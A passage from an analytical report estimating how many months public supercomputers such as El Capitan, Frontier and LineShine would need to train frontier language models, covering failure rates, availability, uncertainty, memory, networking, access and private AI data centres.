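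Copying the data in the background may not avoid the delay, because it competes with training for bandwidth. In *FFTrainer*'s measurements, background saving made each iteration take seven times as long. Another option is to save to drives inside the nodes. Each of Frontier's nodes would store only about 1.5 gigabytes of a 14-terabyte checkpoint, and its drives could write that in about a second. However, if a node fails, its part of the checkpoint may be lost, so the software would need to keep copies elsewhere.

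With a fixed checkpoint interval, a machine twice as large fails twice as often, and each failure stops twice as many chips. The chip-hours lost therefore grow with the square of the machine's size, as *Checkmate* also finds.

### Records from AI clusters

Meta published a log of interruptions for Llama 3 in 2024. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta still used more than 90% of the elapsed time for useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes, including repeated work.

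With the overheads assumed for El Capitan, the failure model gives 87% availability for a job of Llama 3's size. Meta achieved slightly higher availability, so those overheads may be a little too high for a well-run cluster.

The failure rate is harder to predict than the effect of adding chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collected failure rates for two earlier language models, BLOOM and Meta's OPT. *TrainMover* gives another rate from Meta, for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The last column of the table applies each rate to a machine with 45,000 accelerators.

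| Job | GPUs | Reported failures | Failures per million GPU-hours | Minutes between failures on 45,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week | 16–31 | 43–83 |
| OPT | 992 | over 40 in two weeks | at least 120 | at most 11 |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | one every 7.9 hours | 120 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 20 | 67 |

At the two highest rates, a job on all of El Capitan would barely finish a ten-minute restart before the next failure. A developer would need to reduce the failure rate or replace failed nodes without restarting every chip. Even at Llama 3's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would fail every half hour.

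Poor reliability can more than double the length of a run. The same survey describes a run that should have taken about 25 days, judging by its MFU, but took about 57, so its availability was about 44%.

More recent figures show that operators can considerably improve reliability on a new type of accelerator. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on jobs using 1,440 to 2,048 of them. The longest time a job ran without failing rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, as engineers automated the detection and replacement of faulty parts. But the longest run can be much longer than the average. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 2,048 chips would fail every 24 hours on average, and about one run in 26 would last 80 hours by chance. The accelerators were busy for more than 99% of the hours allocated to users, but that figure doesn't give A, because it includes time spent repeating lost work.

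### What a supercomputer's availability figure measures

Supercomputer centres publish availability figures that look much better than these. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates Frontier, reports that the machine was available for 98.49% of 2024, after subtracting planned and unplanned downtime. The average time between interruptions was 665 hours, up from 397 in 2023, mainly because the network and system software became more stable.

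These figures describe the system as a whole. If one node fails, thousands of others can continue with other users' work, but a training job that spans the machine stops. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on all 38,416 of Frontier's accelerators would fail every 1.3 hours, about 500 times as often as the system itself. The 98.49% is therefore only an upper limit on A, and even a job that never failed would lose about 11 hours in a 30-day month.

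### Queues and time limits

On a shared machine, a run also has to wait for other users. ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory that operates Aurora, reports 94.7% utilisation in 2024 for Polaris, a smaller machine. At that level of use, few idle nodes would be available for a large new project.

According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, a job on 5,645 to 9,472 of Frontier's nodes can run for at most 12 hours, so a month of training at that scale would need at least 60 separate jobs. Another queue allows 24 hours, but only for jobs on up to 64 nodes.

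The run loses little time to the time limit itself, since sixty restarts of ten minutes take ten hours, or 1.4% of the month. It can lose far more to waiting, because a job that needs nearly every node can start only when nearly all the other jobs have finished. OLCF gives the largest jobs an eight-day head start in the queue, and a user can queue the next job while the current one is running, but other users' large jobs get the same head start. If the wait between 12-hour jobs averaged 12 hours, the run would use only half of the calendar time even if nothing failed.

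Users can ask for longer time limits or reserve nodes for a fixed period. OLCF charges a project for the whole reservation, whether or not it uses the nodes. It also cancels a reservation if activity stays below 50% for more than 30 minutes, so a project that recovers slowly from a failure could lose its nodes.

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a new cluster before and after it opened to other users. At first, the main problems were hardware failures, maintenance and performance tests. Once other users arrived, every new job also had to wait for enough free nodes. The report estimated that the largest model, with 40 billion parameters, would take about 215 days in total.

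### Yearly allocations

Even without a queue, a project can use only the time that the centre has granted it, measured in node-hours (one node for one hour). OLCF deducts the time used by crashed jobs from the allocation, so a project with 73% availability would use more than a quarter of its node-hours without making progress.

INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme, is the largest source of time on Frontier and Aurora, distributing up to 60% of the allocatable time on both machines. It expects awards for 2027 to be between 500,000 and two million node-hours on each, and applicants who want more have to make a special case. Another programme, ALCC, distributes 10% to 30% of the time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

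Competition is strong. INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and supported 75 projects (OLCF, 2026). The applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours, but 60% of Frontier and Aurora's time would be about 106 million node-hours even if both machines ran all year without stopping.

One large award for 2026 went to a particle physics project led by Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab, which received time on both machines (INCITE, 2026). The table compares the award with a system-month, using the node counts implied by the TOP500 list.

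| System | Nodes | Node-hours in a system-month | Kronfeld's award (node-hours) | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 9,604 | 6.9 million | 1 million | 4.3 days |
| Aurora | 10,624 | 7.6 million | 2 million | 7.8 days |

At an MFU of 30%, the Frontier part of the award would provide about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP even without interruptions, or a quarter of the training compute for Apertus.

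### Testing the formula on Apertus

Apertus is a good test because Alps is a shared machine and the developers published details of the run. They used 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs "over several months". There are three ways to estimate how long the training would take on 4,096 GPUs without interruptions:

| Method | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and a typical MFU | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of peak | 64 |
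| Measured throughput | 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per GPU | 59 |
| Reported GPU-hours | 6 million / (4,096 × 24) | 61 |

The estimates are within 10% of each other. The first is closest to a real conversion, because an analyst could make it without knowing how fast the model trained. But it isn't a fully independent test, because the evidence for the typical MFU included Apertus.

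Training took much longer in practice than the 61 days calculated from the GPU-hours, partly because some of the run used fewer than 4,096 GPUs. On 2,048 GPUs throughout, six million GPU-hours would take 122 days. But even with 4,096 GPUs and a working setup, *Apertus* estimates that training would realistically take about 90 days, including overheads. Dividing 61 by 90 gives an availability of 68%.

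Failures explain part of the difference. The developers saved a checkpoint every 250 iterations, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. According to *Apertus*, saving a checkpoint takes a few seconds and failures occur every few hours. If we assume five seconds per save, four hours between failures and ten minutes per restart, the losses are 0.3% for saving, 5% for repeated work and 4% for restarting. These losses lengthen the run from 61 days to about 67.

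With those figures, the Young/Daly rule would give an interval of about six minutes instead of 24. *Apertus* says the developers used the rule, so their checkpoints may have taken more than five seconds or the failures may have been further apart. Either way, the choice of interval accounts for only a few days.

The other 23 days could include maintenance, slow periods, longer restarts and a safety margin in the estimate. The estimate leaves out the early part of the run, when slow file storage and a GPU driver fault made throughput erratic and a Linux kernel bug crashed nodes.

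The developers also had better access than ordinary users of a shared machine. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre set aside about 1,500 four-GPU nodes for machine learning. It created a separate queue for large jobs, added spare nodes to replace failed ones and extended the time limit to 48 hours. Each job queued the next one once it had started successfully, and saved a checkpoint shortly before its time ran out. An automatic check before each job rejected nodes that were overheating or short of memory. Without these arrangements, availability would probably have been lower than 68%.

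### Values to use for A

For a dedicated machine, 70% to 90% is a reasonable range, with 80% as the default. Llama 3 supports the upper end for a job on about 16,000 chips, and the El Capitan example supports the lower end for a job on 45,000. A value above 90% would need evidence of fewer failures or faster restarts than Meta had in 2024. A new machine could easily fall below 70% in its first months. This range applies when converting a run into system-months, which count only time when the whole machine is working on the run.

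A range of 40% to 70% is more realistic for estimating when a run on a shared machine would finish. The upper end requires reserved nodes and spares, as Apertus had. The lower end assumes that the run spends half its time waiting and does useful work for 80% of the remaining time. Both figures assume that the centre grants enough node-hours for the whole run. An award of two million node-hours a year on Frontier, the top of INCITE's usual range, covers about 2.4% of the machine's time.

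## Worked conversions and their margins of error

### GPT-6 Astra on El Capitan

The calculation below converts GPT-6 Astra's training run into months on El Capitan. It assumes that training uses 35% of the machine's peak speed (U) and that 90% of calendar time produces lasting progress (A). Meta achieved similar percentages when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own cluster of Nvidia chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
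|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | Epoch AI's estimate | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Peak speed of the machine (N × p) | 45,000 × 0.98 petaflop/s | 44.1 exaflop/s |
| Speed while training | 44.1 × 0.35 | 15.4 exaflop/s |
| Average speed over calendar time | 15.4 × 0.9 | 13.9 exaflop/s |
| Work in one system-month | 13.9 × 10^18 × 2.592 × 10^6 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| System-months | 9.4 × 10^26 / 3.6 × 10^25 | 26 |

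El Capitan would need a little over two years. Each month, it would do almost as much computation as the whole training run of Llama 3.1 405B.

Both efficiency figures are optimistic for this machine. El Capitan's benchmark results suggest a utilisation of 11% to 31%, and a job on 45,000 accelerators fails more often than Meta's did on 16,384. With a utilisation of 25% and an availability of 80%, the run would take 41 months. A run as efficient as a good industrial one would take 26 months, but 41 is a better guess for El Capitan with present software. Nvidia's tests suggest that FP8 would speed up training by about a fifth, which would take roughly four months off the 26.

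### Other runs and other machines

The next table uses 35% and 90% for every machine, so the differences between columns come only from the hardware. All times are in system-months unless marked as days.

| Training run | FLOP | El Capitan | Frontier | JUPITER Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 8 days | 25 days | 16 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
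| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 14 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 26 | 78 | 49 |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan about three months. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less compute than that, so El Capitan could have trained any one of those models in about three months or less.

The machines probably differ more than the table implies. Singh and colleagues' largest test on Frontier reached an MFU of about 17%. At that rate and 80% availability, training GPT-6 Astra on Frontier would take 181 months, or about 15 years. The Apertus run on Alps, a system similar to JUPITER, supports assuming an MFU of about 30% for JUPITER, which gives 65 months at the same availability.

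The formula stops working for very small runs. Transformer describes 10^27 FLOP as enough to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a million times, which implies about 10^21 FLOP per run. By the formula, El Capitan would finish one run in 72 seconds. In practice, starting the job would take longer than that, and no sensible batch of text would be large enough to keep 45,000 accelerators busy on such a small model.

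### What the shortcuts do to the answer

Many comparisons skip the utilisation and availability terms and divide the training compute by a single published speed. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 363 exaflop/s-months, so dividing 363 by a speed in exaflop/s gives the time in months.

| Speed used for El Capitan | Exaflop/s | Months | Compared with 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rmax | 1.809 | 200 | 7.7 times as long |
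| Rpeak | 2.821 | 129 | 4.9 times as long |
| HPL-MxP score, multiplied by U and A | 5.3 | 69 | 2.6 times as long |
| HPL-MxP score | 16.7 | 22 | 17% shorter |
| Dense BF16 peak | 44.1 | 8 | less than a third |
| BF16 peak with the sparsity bonus | 88.3 | 4 | less than a sixth |

The longest and shortest answers differ by a factor of almost 50, though all use real specifications or benchmark results for the same machine.

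Dividing by Rmax can also rank machines in the wrong order. It gives 165 months for LineShine and 200 for El Capitan, even though El Capitan's peak BF16 speed is four times LineShine's.

The HPL-MxP score comes closest by coincidence. El Capitan's score is 38% of its dense BF16 peak, and the assumed utilisation and availability multiply to 31.5%. A well-tuned benchmark score should be much further above training speed. If engineers raised El Capitan's score to 78% of peak, the share Frontier reaches, it would be about 34 exaflop/s and the shortcut would give 11 months, even though the machine would train models no faster than before.

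The same shortcut fails badly on Frontier, whose score of 11.4 exaflop/s gives 32 months for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 78 months from the formula with U at 35% and 181 with the utilisation from Singh and colleagues' test. The shortcut does better on Aurora, where it gives 31 months and the formula gives about 38 if a language model could match the speed of the large weather model that researchers trained there. Finding out which machine the shortcut suits requires measuring training speed, and that measurement makes the shortcut unnecessary. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), from the Russian publisher Открытые системы, confirms that the scores of El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier had not changed by November, so these comparisons still apply to the current list.

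### LineShine

For LineShine, the HPL-MxP score is the only published speed that comes from a whole-machine test in short number formats and resembles language-model training at all. TOP500 (2026) gives it as 7.92 exaflop/s, so GPT-6 Astra would take

363 / 7.92 = 46 months.

This is better read as a minimum. The score is 72% of the machine's BF16 peak, higher than any large training run in the published tests has reached, and it includes no time for interruptions.

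One way to correct it is to use efficiencies measured on other machines. Training ran at 28% of the HPL-MxP speed in the largest language-model test on Frontier and at 83% in the weather-model run on Aurora. Applying those shares to LineShine, with 80% availability, gives about 70 to 200 months. The training of an atomic-interaction model on LineShine itself suggests 12% to 24% of the BF16 peak, which gives about 170 to 350 months. The two ranges barely overlap. The first relies on machines with different chips, and the second on a model whose calculations are less regular than a language model's. Until someone publishes a language-model test on LineShine, the evidence supports only a range of about 6 to 29 years.

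### Combining the uncertainties

The formula only multiplies and divides its inputs, so it is convenient to express each input's uncertainty as a factor. For example, a utilisation of 25% with a factor of 1.6 means a range from 16% (25 / 1.6) to 40% (25 × 1.6).

The factor for C matters most, and choosing it for GPT-6 Astra takes some judgement. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's definitions of its confidence labels. An estimate is "Confident", with a factor of 3, if a developer discloses in a technical paper that it used, say, 30,000 H100s for 45 days. It is "Likely", with a factor of 10, if the evidence is a detailed leak, the size of a data centre or a vague statement from a trustworthy source. OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra fits "Likely" because the company gave the approximate number of GPUs and called the run its largest so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome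 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but those details do not show how long the run took.

A factor of 10 still seems too wide a margin of error. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would take 109 days to perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that amount would take 11 days, which is implausibly short for OpenAI's largest run, and ten times as much would take three years. The calculation below uses a factor of 3, which corresponds to runs of 36 to 326 days and covers most of what OpenAI could have done with about that many chips.

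It would be too pessimistic to multiply the factors for all the inputs together. That would assume that every error pushes the answer in the same direction by its full amount. If the errors are independent, some will offset others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and for independent errors the squares of the ranges add up:

**ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²)**

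f₁ to f₄ are the factors for the four inputs, F is the factor for the answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. If each input factor gives a 90% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, F also gives a 90% interval.

The table applies this method to GPT-6 Astra, whose developer has disclosed little, and to Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published the parameter and token counts. Each input's share is its fraction of the sum of squares.

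| Input | Central value for El Capitan | Factor for GPT-6 Astra | Share | Factor for Llama 3.1 405B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 9.4 × 10^26 or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 84% | 1.1 | 4% |
| Utilisation (U) | 25% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Availability (A) | 80% | 1.13 | 1% | 1.13 | 6% |
| Peak speed (N × p) | 44.1 exaflop/s | 1.03 | under 1% | 1.03 | under 1% |
| Combined (F) | | 3.3 | | 1.6 | |

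For GPT-6 Astra, the central estimate is 41 months, with a 90% interval of about 12 to 137 months. The first calculation's estimate of 26 months falls within this interval. If C were uncertain by a factor of 10, the interval would widen to between 4 and about 430 months.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the central estimate is 1.7 months, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.7 months. The factor of 1.1 for C allows for the attention arithmetic that the 6ND rule omits, which adds about 8% for texts of the length Meta mostly used. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty is about how well the software would run on El Capitan.

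The most useful new evidence differs between the two cases. If engineers trained a large language model on El Capitan for a day and measured its utilisation to within 10%, the combined factor for Llama 3.1 405B would fall from 1.6 to 1.2, but the one for GPT-6 Astra would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0. If OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's training compute to the 30% accuracy that the European Commission expects of providers, that would narrow the model's interval much more, to between 24 and 71 months.

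Comparisons between two machines are more reliable than the number of months for either, because GPT-6 Astra's training compute is the same in both conversions and cancels out. At equal utilisation and availability, JUPITER would take 1.9 times as long as El Capitan to train any model large enough to occupy both. Comparisons between two models on one machine are also more reliable, because most of the uncertainty about the machine cancels out, but the uncertainty about each model's training compute remains.

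### When the estimate of C already contains a utilisation

The calculation above treats the errors in C and U as independent. That is reasonable for Llama 3.1 405B, because an analyst can count its operations without knowing anything about the chips. It is less reasonable when C comes from the hardware method, which already includes an assumed utilisation.

Take the example of 30,000 H100s running for 45 days. An analyst who assumes a utilisation of 30% estimates C at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and one who assumes 50% gets 5.8 × 10^25. If both then convert their figures with 35% utilisation and 90% availability for El Capitan, they get 0.96 and 1.6 months. But suppose that each uses the same utilisation for El Capitan as for the H100s. It then appears above and below the line and cancels out:

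(30,000 × 0.989 petaflop/s × 45 days) / (45,000 × 0.98 petaflop/s × 0.9) = 34 days, or 1.1 months.

Both analysts now get the same answer without needing an operation count, because they only compare the peak speeds of the two machines and adjust for the time El Capitan would lose to interruptions.

The comparison for GPT-6 Astra works in the same way. PC Gamer identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, and 100,000 of them have a combined BF16 peak of about 250 exaflop/s, 5.7 times El Capitan's. Each month of the original run therefore corresponds to 5.7 months on El Capitan at equal utilisation, before allowing for interruptions. If the run took 109 days, or 3.6 months, at 40% utilisation, then

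3.6 × 5.7 × (0.40 / 0.35) / 0.9 = 26 months.

This agrees with the first calculation, but that doesn't show that either is right. The 109 days came from dividing Epoch AI's estimate by the assumed speed of the chips, so multiplying by that speed just gives the estimate back. If Epoch AI had started from the number of chips and a guess at utilisation, even the 109 days would be a weak check on its figure.

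When C does come from hardware, it is better to estimate the length of the original run and the ratio of the two utilisations directly. The ratio may be easier to judge than either utilisation alone, since a model that runs inefficiently on one machine will often run inefficiently on another. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with many small experts tends to lower utilisation on both, so part of the error cancels, and treating the errors as independent makes the interval too wide. The errors do not cancel fully, because the racks OpenAI used link far more chips directly than El Capitan's nodes do.

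### A checklist for published comparisons

Five questions catch most of the errors in claims that compare AI training with a supercomputer:

1. Is the number an amount of work or a speed, and is the unit right? The article from Открытые системы prints LineShine's Linpack result as 2198 EFLOPS, a thousand times too high. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's 363 exaflop/s-months by that figure would give five days.
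2. Which number format does the speed refer to? An FP64 speed makes training look far too slow. A short-format speed that includes the sparsity bonus makes it look twice as fast as the dense peak.
3. Is the speed a theoretical peak or a sustained one, and if sustained, on what program? A peak still needs a utilisation figure. A measured training speed does not, and a benchmark score is no substitute for either.
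4. Does the claim involve the whole machine or only part of it, and for how long? Researchers often test a small share of the chips for a few minutes and multiply up, which ignores both failures and the loss of efficiency at larger scales.
5. Which stages of training does the figure include? A company's experiments can use several times as much computing as the final run.

The last question can be hard to answer even with a good database. Our World in Data describes its training compute figures as pretraining plus fine-tuning, but Epoch AI, which supplies them, says in its documentation that it records fine-tuning in a separate column. The difference is usually small for older models, but it could matter for GPT-6 Astra, because PC Gamer reports that a big part of the computing apparently went into safety and alignment. Axios reports that OpenAI also used other models in a significant role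 to supervise the training, and it is unclear whether any estimate includes those models' operations.

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* argues that LineShine leads in FP64 but is "not a world-leading AI training machine", citing its fourth place on HPL-MxP as proof.

The article compares speeds, not amounts of work, so it can support a ranking but not an estimate of how long any model would take to train. It handles number formats well, because it uses HPL-MxP instead of the TOP500, which it notes ranks machines by FP64 Linpack. The HPL-MxP score is also a sustained speed, but for factorising one enormous matrix rather than training a model. Frontier is third on that list with only a third of El Capitan's BF16 peak, so a machine's rank is weak evidence about its training speed.

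As for the share of the machine, the score comes from a large benchmark run lasting hours at most, whereas a training run would have to keep the same processors working together for years. The article also doesn't distinguish between stages of training. HPL-MxP resembles pretraining, which is mostly matrix multiplication, but it is a poorer guide to reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates attempts at each task. Generating each token requires the chips to read the parameters from memory again, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

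Tom's Hardware is still right about LineShine, and the case is stronger than its evidence suggests. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is 2.1 times LineShine's, but its BF16 peak is four times LineShine's. The HPL-MxP list also omits the largest AI clusters, whose owners have not submitted results. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra have a combined BF16 peak about 23 times LineShine's.

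## Judging which systems could host a frontier run

A machine with enough theoretical speed may still be unable to host a training run. The model has to fit in memory, the network has to keep up with the chips, and the training software has to work on them. The owner also has to be willing and permitted to give up the whole machine for months. Access is a harder problem than the technical requirements, which the leading public supercomputers mostly meet.

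### Memory

During training, the chips store much more than the parameters themselves. A common setup uses BF16 arithmetic and an optimiser called Adam, which decides how far to adjust each parameter from running averages of past adjustments. It needs 16 bytes per parameter:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| BF16 copy, for the matrix multiplications | 2 |
| Gradient, the calculated effect of the parameter on the error | 2 |
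| 32-bit master copy | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

The master copy is needed because BF16 is so imprecise that adding a tiny adjustment to a number would often leave it unchanged. At 16 bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 16 terabytes. Dash and colleagues get 14 terabytes from slightly different assumptions.

The chips also have to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. A model with 128 layers and a width of 25,600 has about a trillion parameters. If the chips keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest, they store 128 × 25,600 × 2 bytes, or 6.6 megabytes, for each token. A batch of 16 million tokens would need 105 terabytes if the machine held all of it at once, bringing the total to about 121 terabytes.

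El Capitan's 45,000 accelerators have 128 gigabytes of memory each, or 5.8 petabytes in total, nearly 50 times what the run needs. Alps has about one petabyte on its GPUs, eight times the requirement. A mixture-of-experts model has to store its inactive parameters too, but even ten trillion parameters would take only 160 terabytes. Memory therefore rules out small clusters but none of the leading public machines.

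Memory is tightest on LineShine, where each processor has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory. One copy of the trillion-parameter model would need at least 500 processors, compared with 125 accelerators on El Capitan. Software could ease this by moving the master copy and the two averages to the processor's slower memory, since they take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter and are needed only once per batch.

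### Network

For a dense model, the main traffic between nodes comes from combining the gradients after each batch. TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan's network as Slingshot 11, which gives each accelerator a link of 25 gigabytes a second. Suppose that each copy of the trillion-parameter model occupies 256 accelerators. Each then holds the gradients for 3.9 billion parameters, or 7.8 gigabytes. The usual method of combining them sends about twice that amount over the link:

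2 × 7.8 / 25 = 0.6 seconds.

A batch of 16 million tokens requires 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which takes El Capitan 8.7 seconds at 25% of its peak speed. Exchanging data would add at most 7% to that time, and software can do part of the exchange during the calculation.

Mixture-of-experts models are much more demanding. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. The numbers travel to the experts and back, in both the forward and the backward pass, so with two bytes per number each token generates

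7,168 × 2 × 8 × 4 × 58 = 27 million bytes

of traffic. If nearly all of the experts are on other nodes, El Capitan's link needs 1.1 milliseconds to carry it. The arithmetic for the token takes only 0.9 milliseconds at 25% of peak. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on four nodes, which would roughly halve the traffic, but the network would still be busy for more than half as long as the chips. Frontier, Alps and JUPITER also have 25-gigabyte links, so a developer using any of these machines would have good reason to choose a dense model or one with fewer, larger experts.

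LineShine uses its own interconnect, LingQi, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The best evidence on its performance comes from the atomic-interaction model that researchers trained on LineShine. Training ran efficiently across the machine only when the batch grew with the number of nodes.

### Software

Most training software assumes Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. JUPITER and Alps have those chips, so a developer could move an existing setup to them with few changes. El Capitan and Frontier need AMD's equivalent of CUDA, and Aurora needs Intel's. PyTorch runs on both, but researchers have had to rewrite individual operations to get good speeds. LUMI in Finland has the same accelerators as Frontier, and IT Brief UK lists training neural networks in European languages among its main jobs, which is evidence that the AMD software is good enough for regular use.

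Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. In *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 翁 (2026) reports that LineShine's operators have adapted more than 220 scientific applications to the machine and run 22 at a scale of ten million cores, close to the whole system. But scientific applications need different software from language-model training, so this work is weak evidence of how much tuning a large training run would need.

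### Access and mission

A run needs the whole machine for months, and public owners have promised the time to other users. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, paid for El Capitan so that three weapons laboratories could simulate warheads instead of testing them. Most of El Capitan's work is classified, so a training run there would need staff with security clearances and a way to bring in trillions of tokens of text. It would also displace the warhead simulations. Only the government could decide to do that, most likely for a model it wanted for national security.

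Frontier and Aurora serve open science. The Department of Energy charges nothing for the time if researchers intend to publish, but a company that wants to keep its results secret has to pay the full cost. The usual awards are too small for a frontier run. Even the top of INCITE's usual range would provide less training compute on either machine than Apertus took. The department would have to set aside its normal process to host a frontier run. That is more plausible than it was two years ago, because in November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which 翁 describes as an effort to apply the supercomputers of national laboratories and private companies to AI and science.

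JUPITER belongs to a joint undertaking of the European Union and participating countries, and Alps belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Both owners already count AI training as part of their purpose. The Swiss centre set aside more than half of Alps' GPUs for machine learning, which is the closest any of these owners has come to hosting a large language-model run. Even a willing owner would have to keep some nodes as spares. JUPITER passed one exaflop/s in a run that used all 5,884 of its nodes for two hours and seven minutes. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, doubts that any ordinary application will repeat this, because a machine that size rarely has every node working.

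The Shenzhen centre built LineShine without accelerators because US export controls kept it from getting American GPUs (翁). The Chinese government could presumably reserve the machine for a national model, but Chinese developers have faster sites available, as the figures for Huawei's data centre below show.

### The largest run each machine could finish in a year

The table assumes the owner commits the entire machine for 12 months of 30 days, with 80% availability. The utilisation figures come from tests on each machine or a similar one. El Capitan's comes from its HPL-MxP score.

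| System | Largest published training work | MFU | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | No published language-model run | 25% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Aurora | Weather model with 40 billion parameters; tests of a 220-billion-parameter language model | 25% of 29 exaflop/s | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| JUPITER | Large weather model | 30% | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Alps | Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained to completion | 30% | 8 × 10^25 |
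| Frontier | Speed tests of language models with up to a trillion parameters | 17% | 6 × 10^25 |
| LineShine | Atomic-interaction model with over a billion parameters | uncertain | 3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 |

None of these systems could finish a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a year, and El Capitan would complete less than a third of it. But El Capitan, Aurora and JUPITER could each complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Aurora's yearly total would rise to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP if a language model could match the speed of the large weather model. Frontier's would rise by about two-thirds if engineers could reach at full scale the 28% utilisation that Singh and colleagues achieved on about a tenth of the machine.

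Alps is the only one of the six systems that has completed a large language model, and that run used about 9% of its yearly capacity. So far, the share of the machine that researchers could get and the size of model they wanted to build have limited public training well before hardware speed would have.

### Private AI data centres

Estimates for private sites usually come in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, and the speeds in its directory show that it compares chips by their 8-bit speed. An MI300A's dense FP8 peak is 1,960 teraflop/s and an H100's is 1,979, so El Capitan comes to

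45,000 × 1,960 / 1,979 = 44,600 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI gave the following figures for the five largest AI data centres in late November 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. El Capitan's power figure comes from the TOP500 list, so it is only roughly comparable.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Multiple of El Capitan |
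|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 33 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 23 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 18 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 17 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 17 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 | 1.8 |
| El Capitan, California | US government | 44,600 | 30 | 1 |

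These figures go out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the SpaceX site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, but in September Epoch AI's summary of its research still named New Carlisle as the largest site, at roughly 700,000. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* raised that site's figure to 818,000 in October, when Epoch AI's researchers judged that two more buildings had come into use.

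The August estimate for Colossus 2 is fairly solid because SpaceX published chip counts in a stock-market filing. The filing described a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, these 440,000 chips equal 1.1 million H100s. For sites without such disclosures, the researchers often have to work from satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

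A site's total is also an upper limit on what one training run could use. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division share Colossus 2. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre and notes that the owner may not have networked them together. A single run using all of Colossus 2, at the 35% utilisation and 90% availability of an efficient industrial run, would match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 24 days. OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, which is a quarter of Abilene's current capacity and more than five times El Capitan's.

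Nine of the top ten supercomputers support BF16 arithmetic. Together they provide about 165 exaflop/s in that format, counting Aurora at its sustained clock speed. This equals 167,000 H100s, or a ninth of one company's cluster, Colossus 2.

H100-equivalents can overstate a machine's training capacity when they are based on 8-bit speed that training can't use. LineShine would count as 22,000 H100-equivalents by its 8-bit integer speed, but only 11,000 by its BF16 speed.

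### Chinese sites

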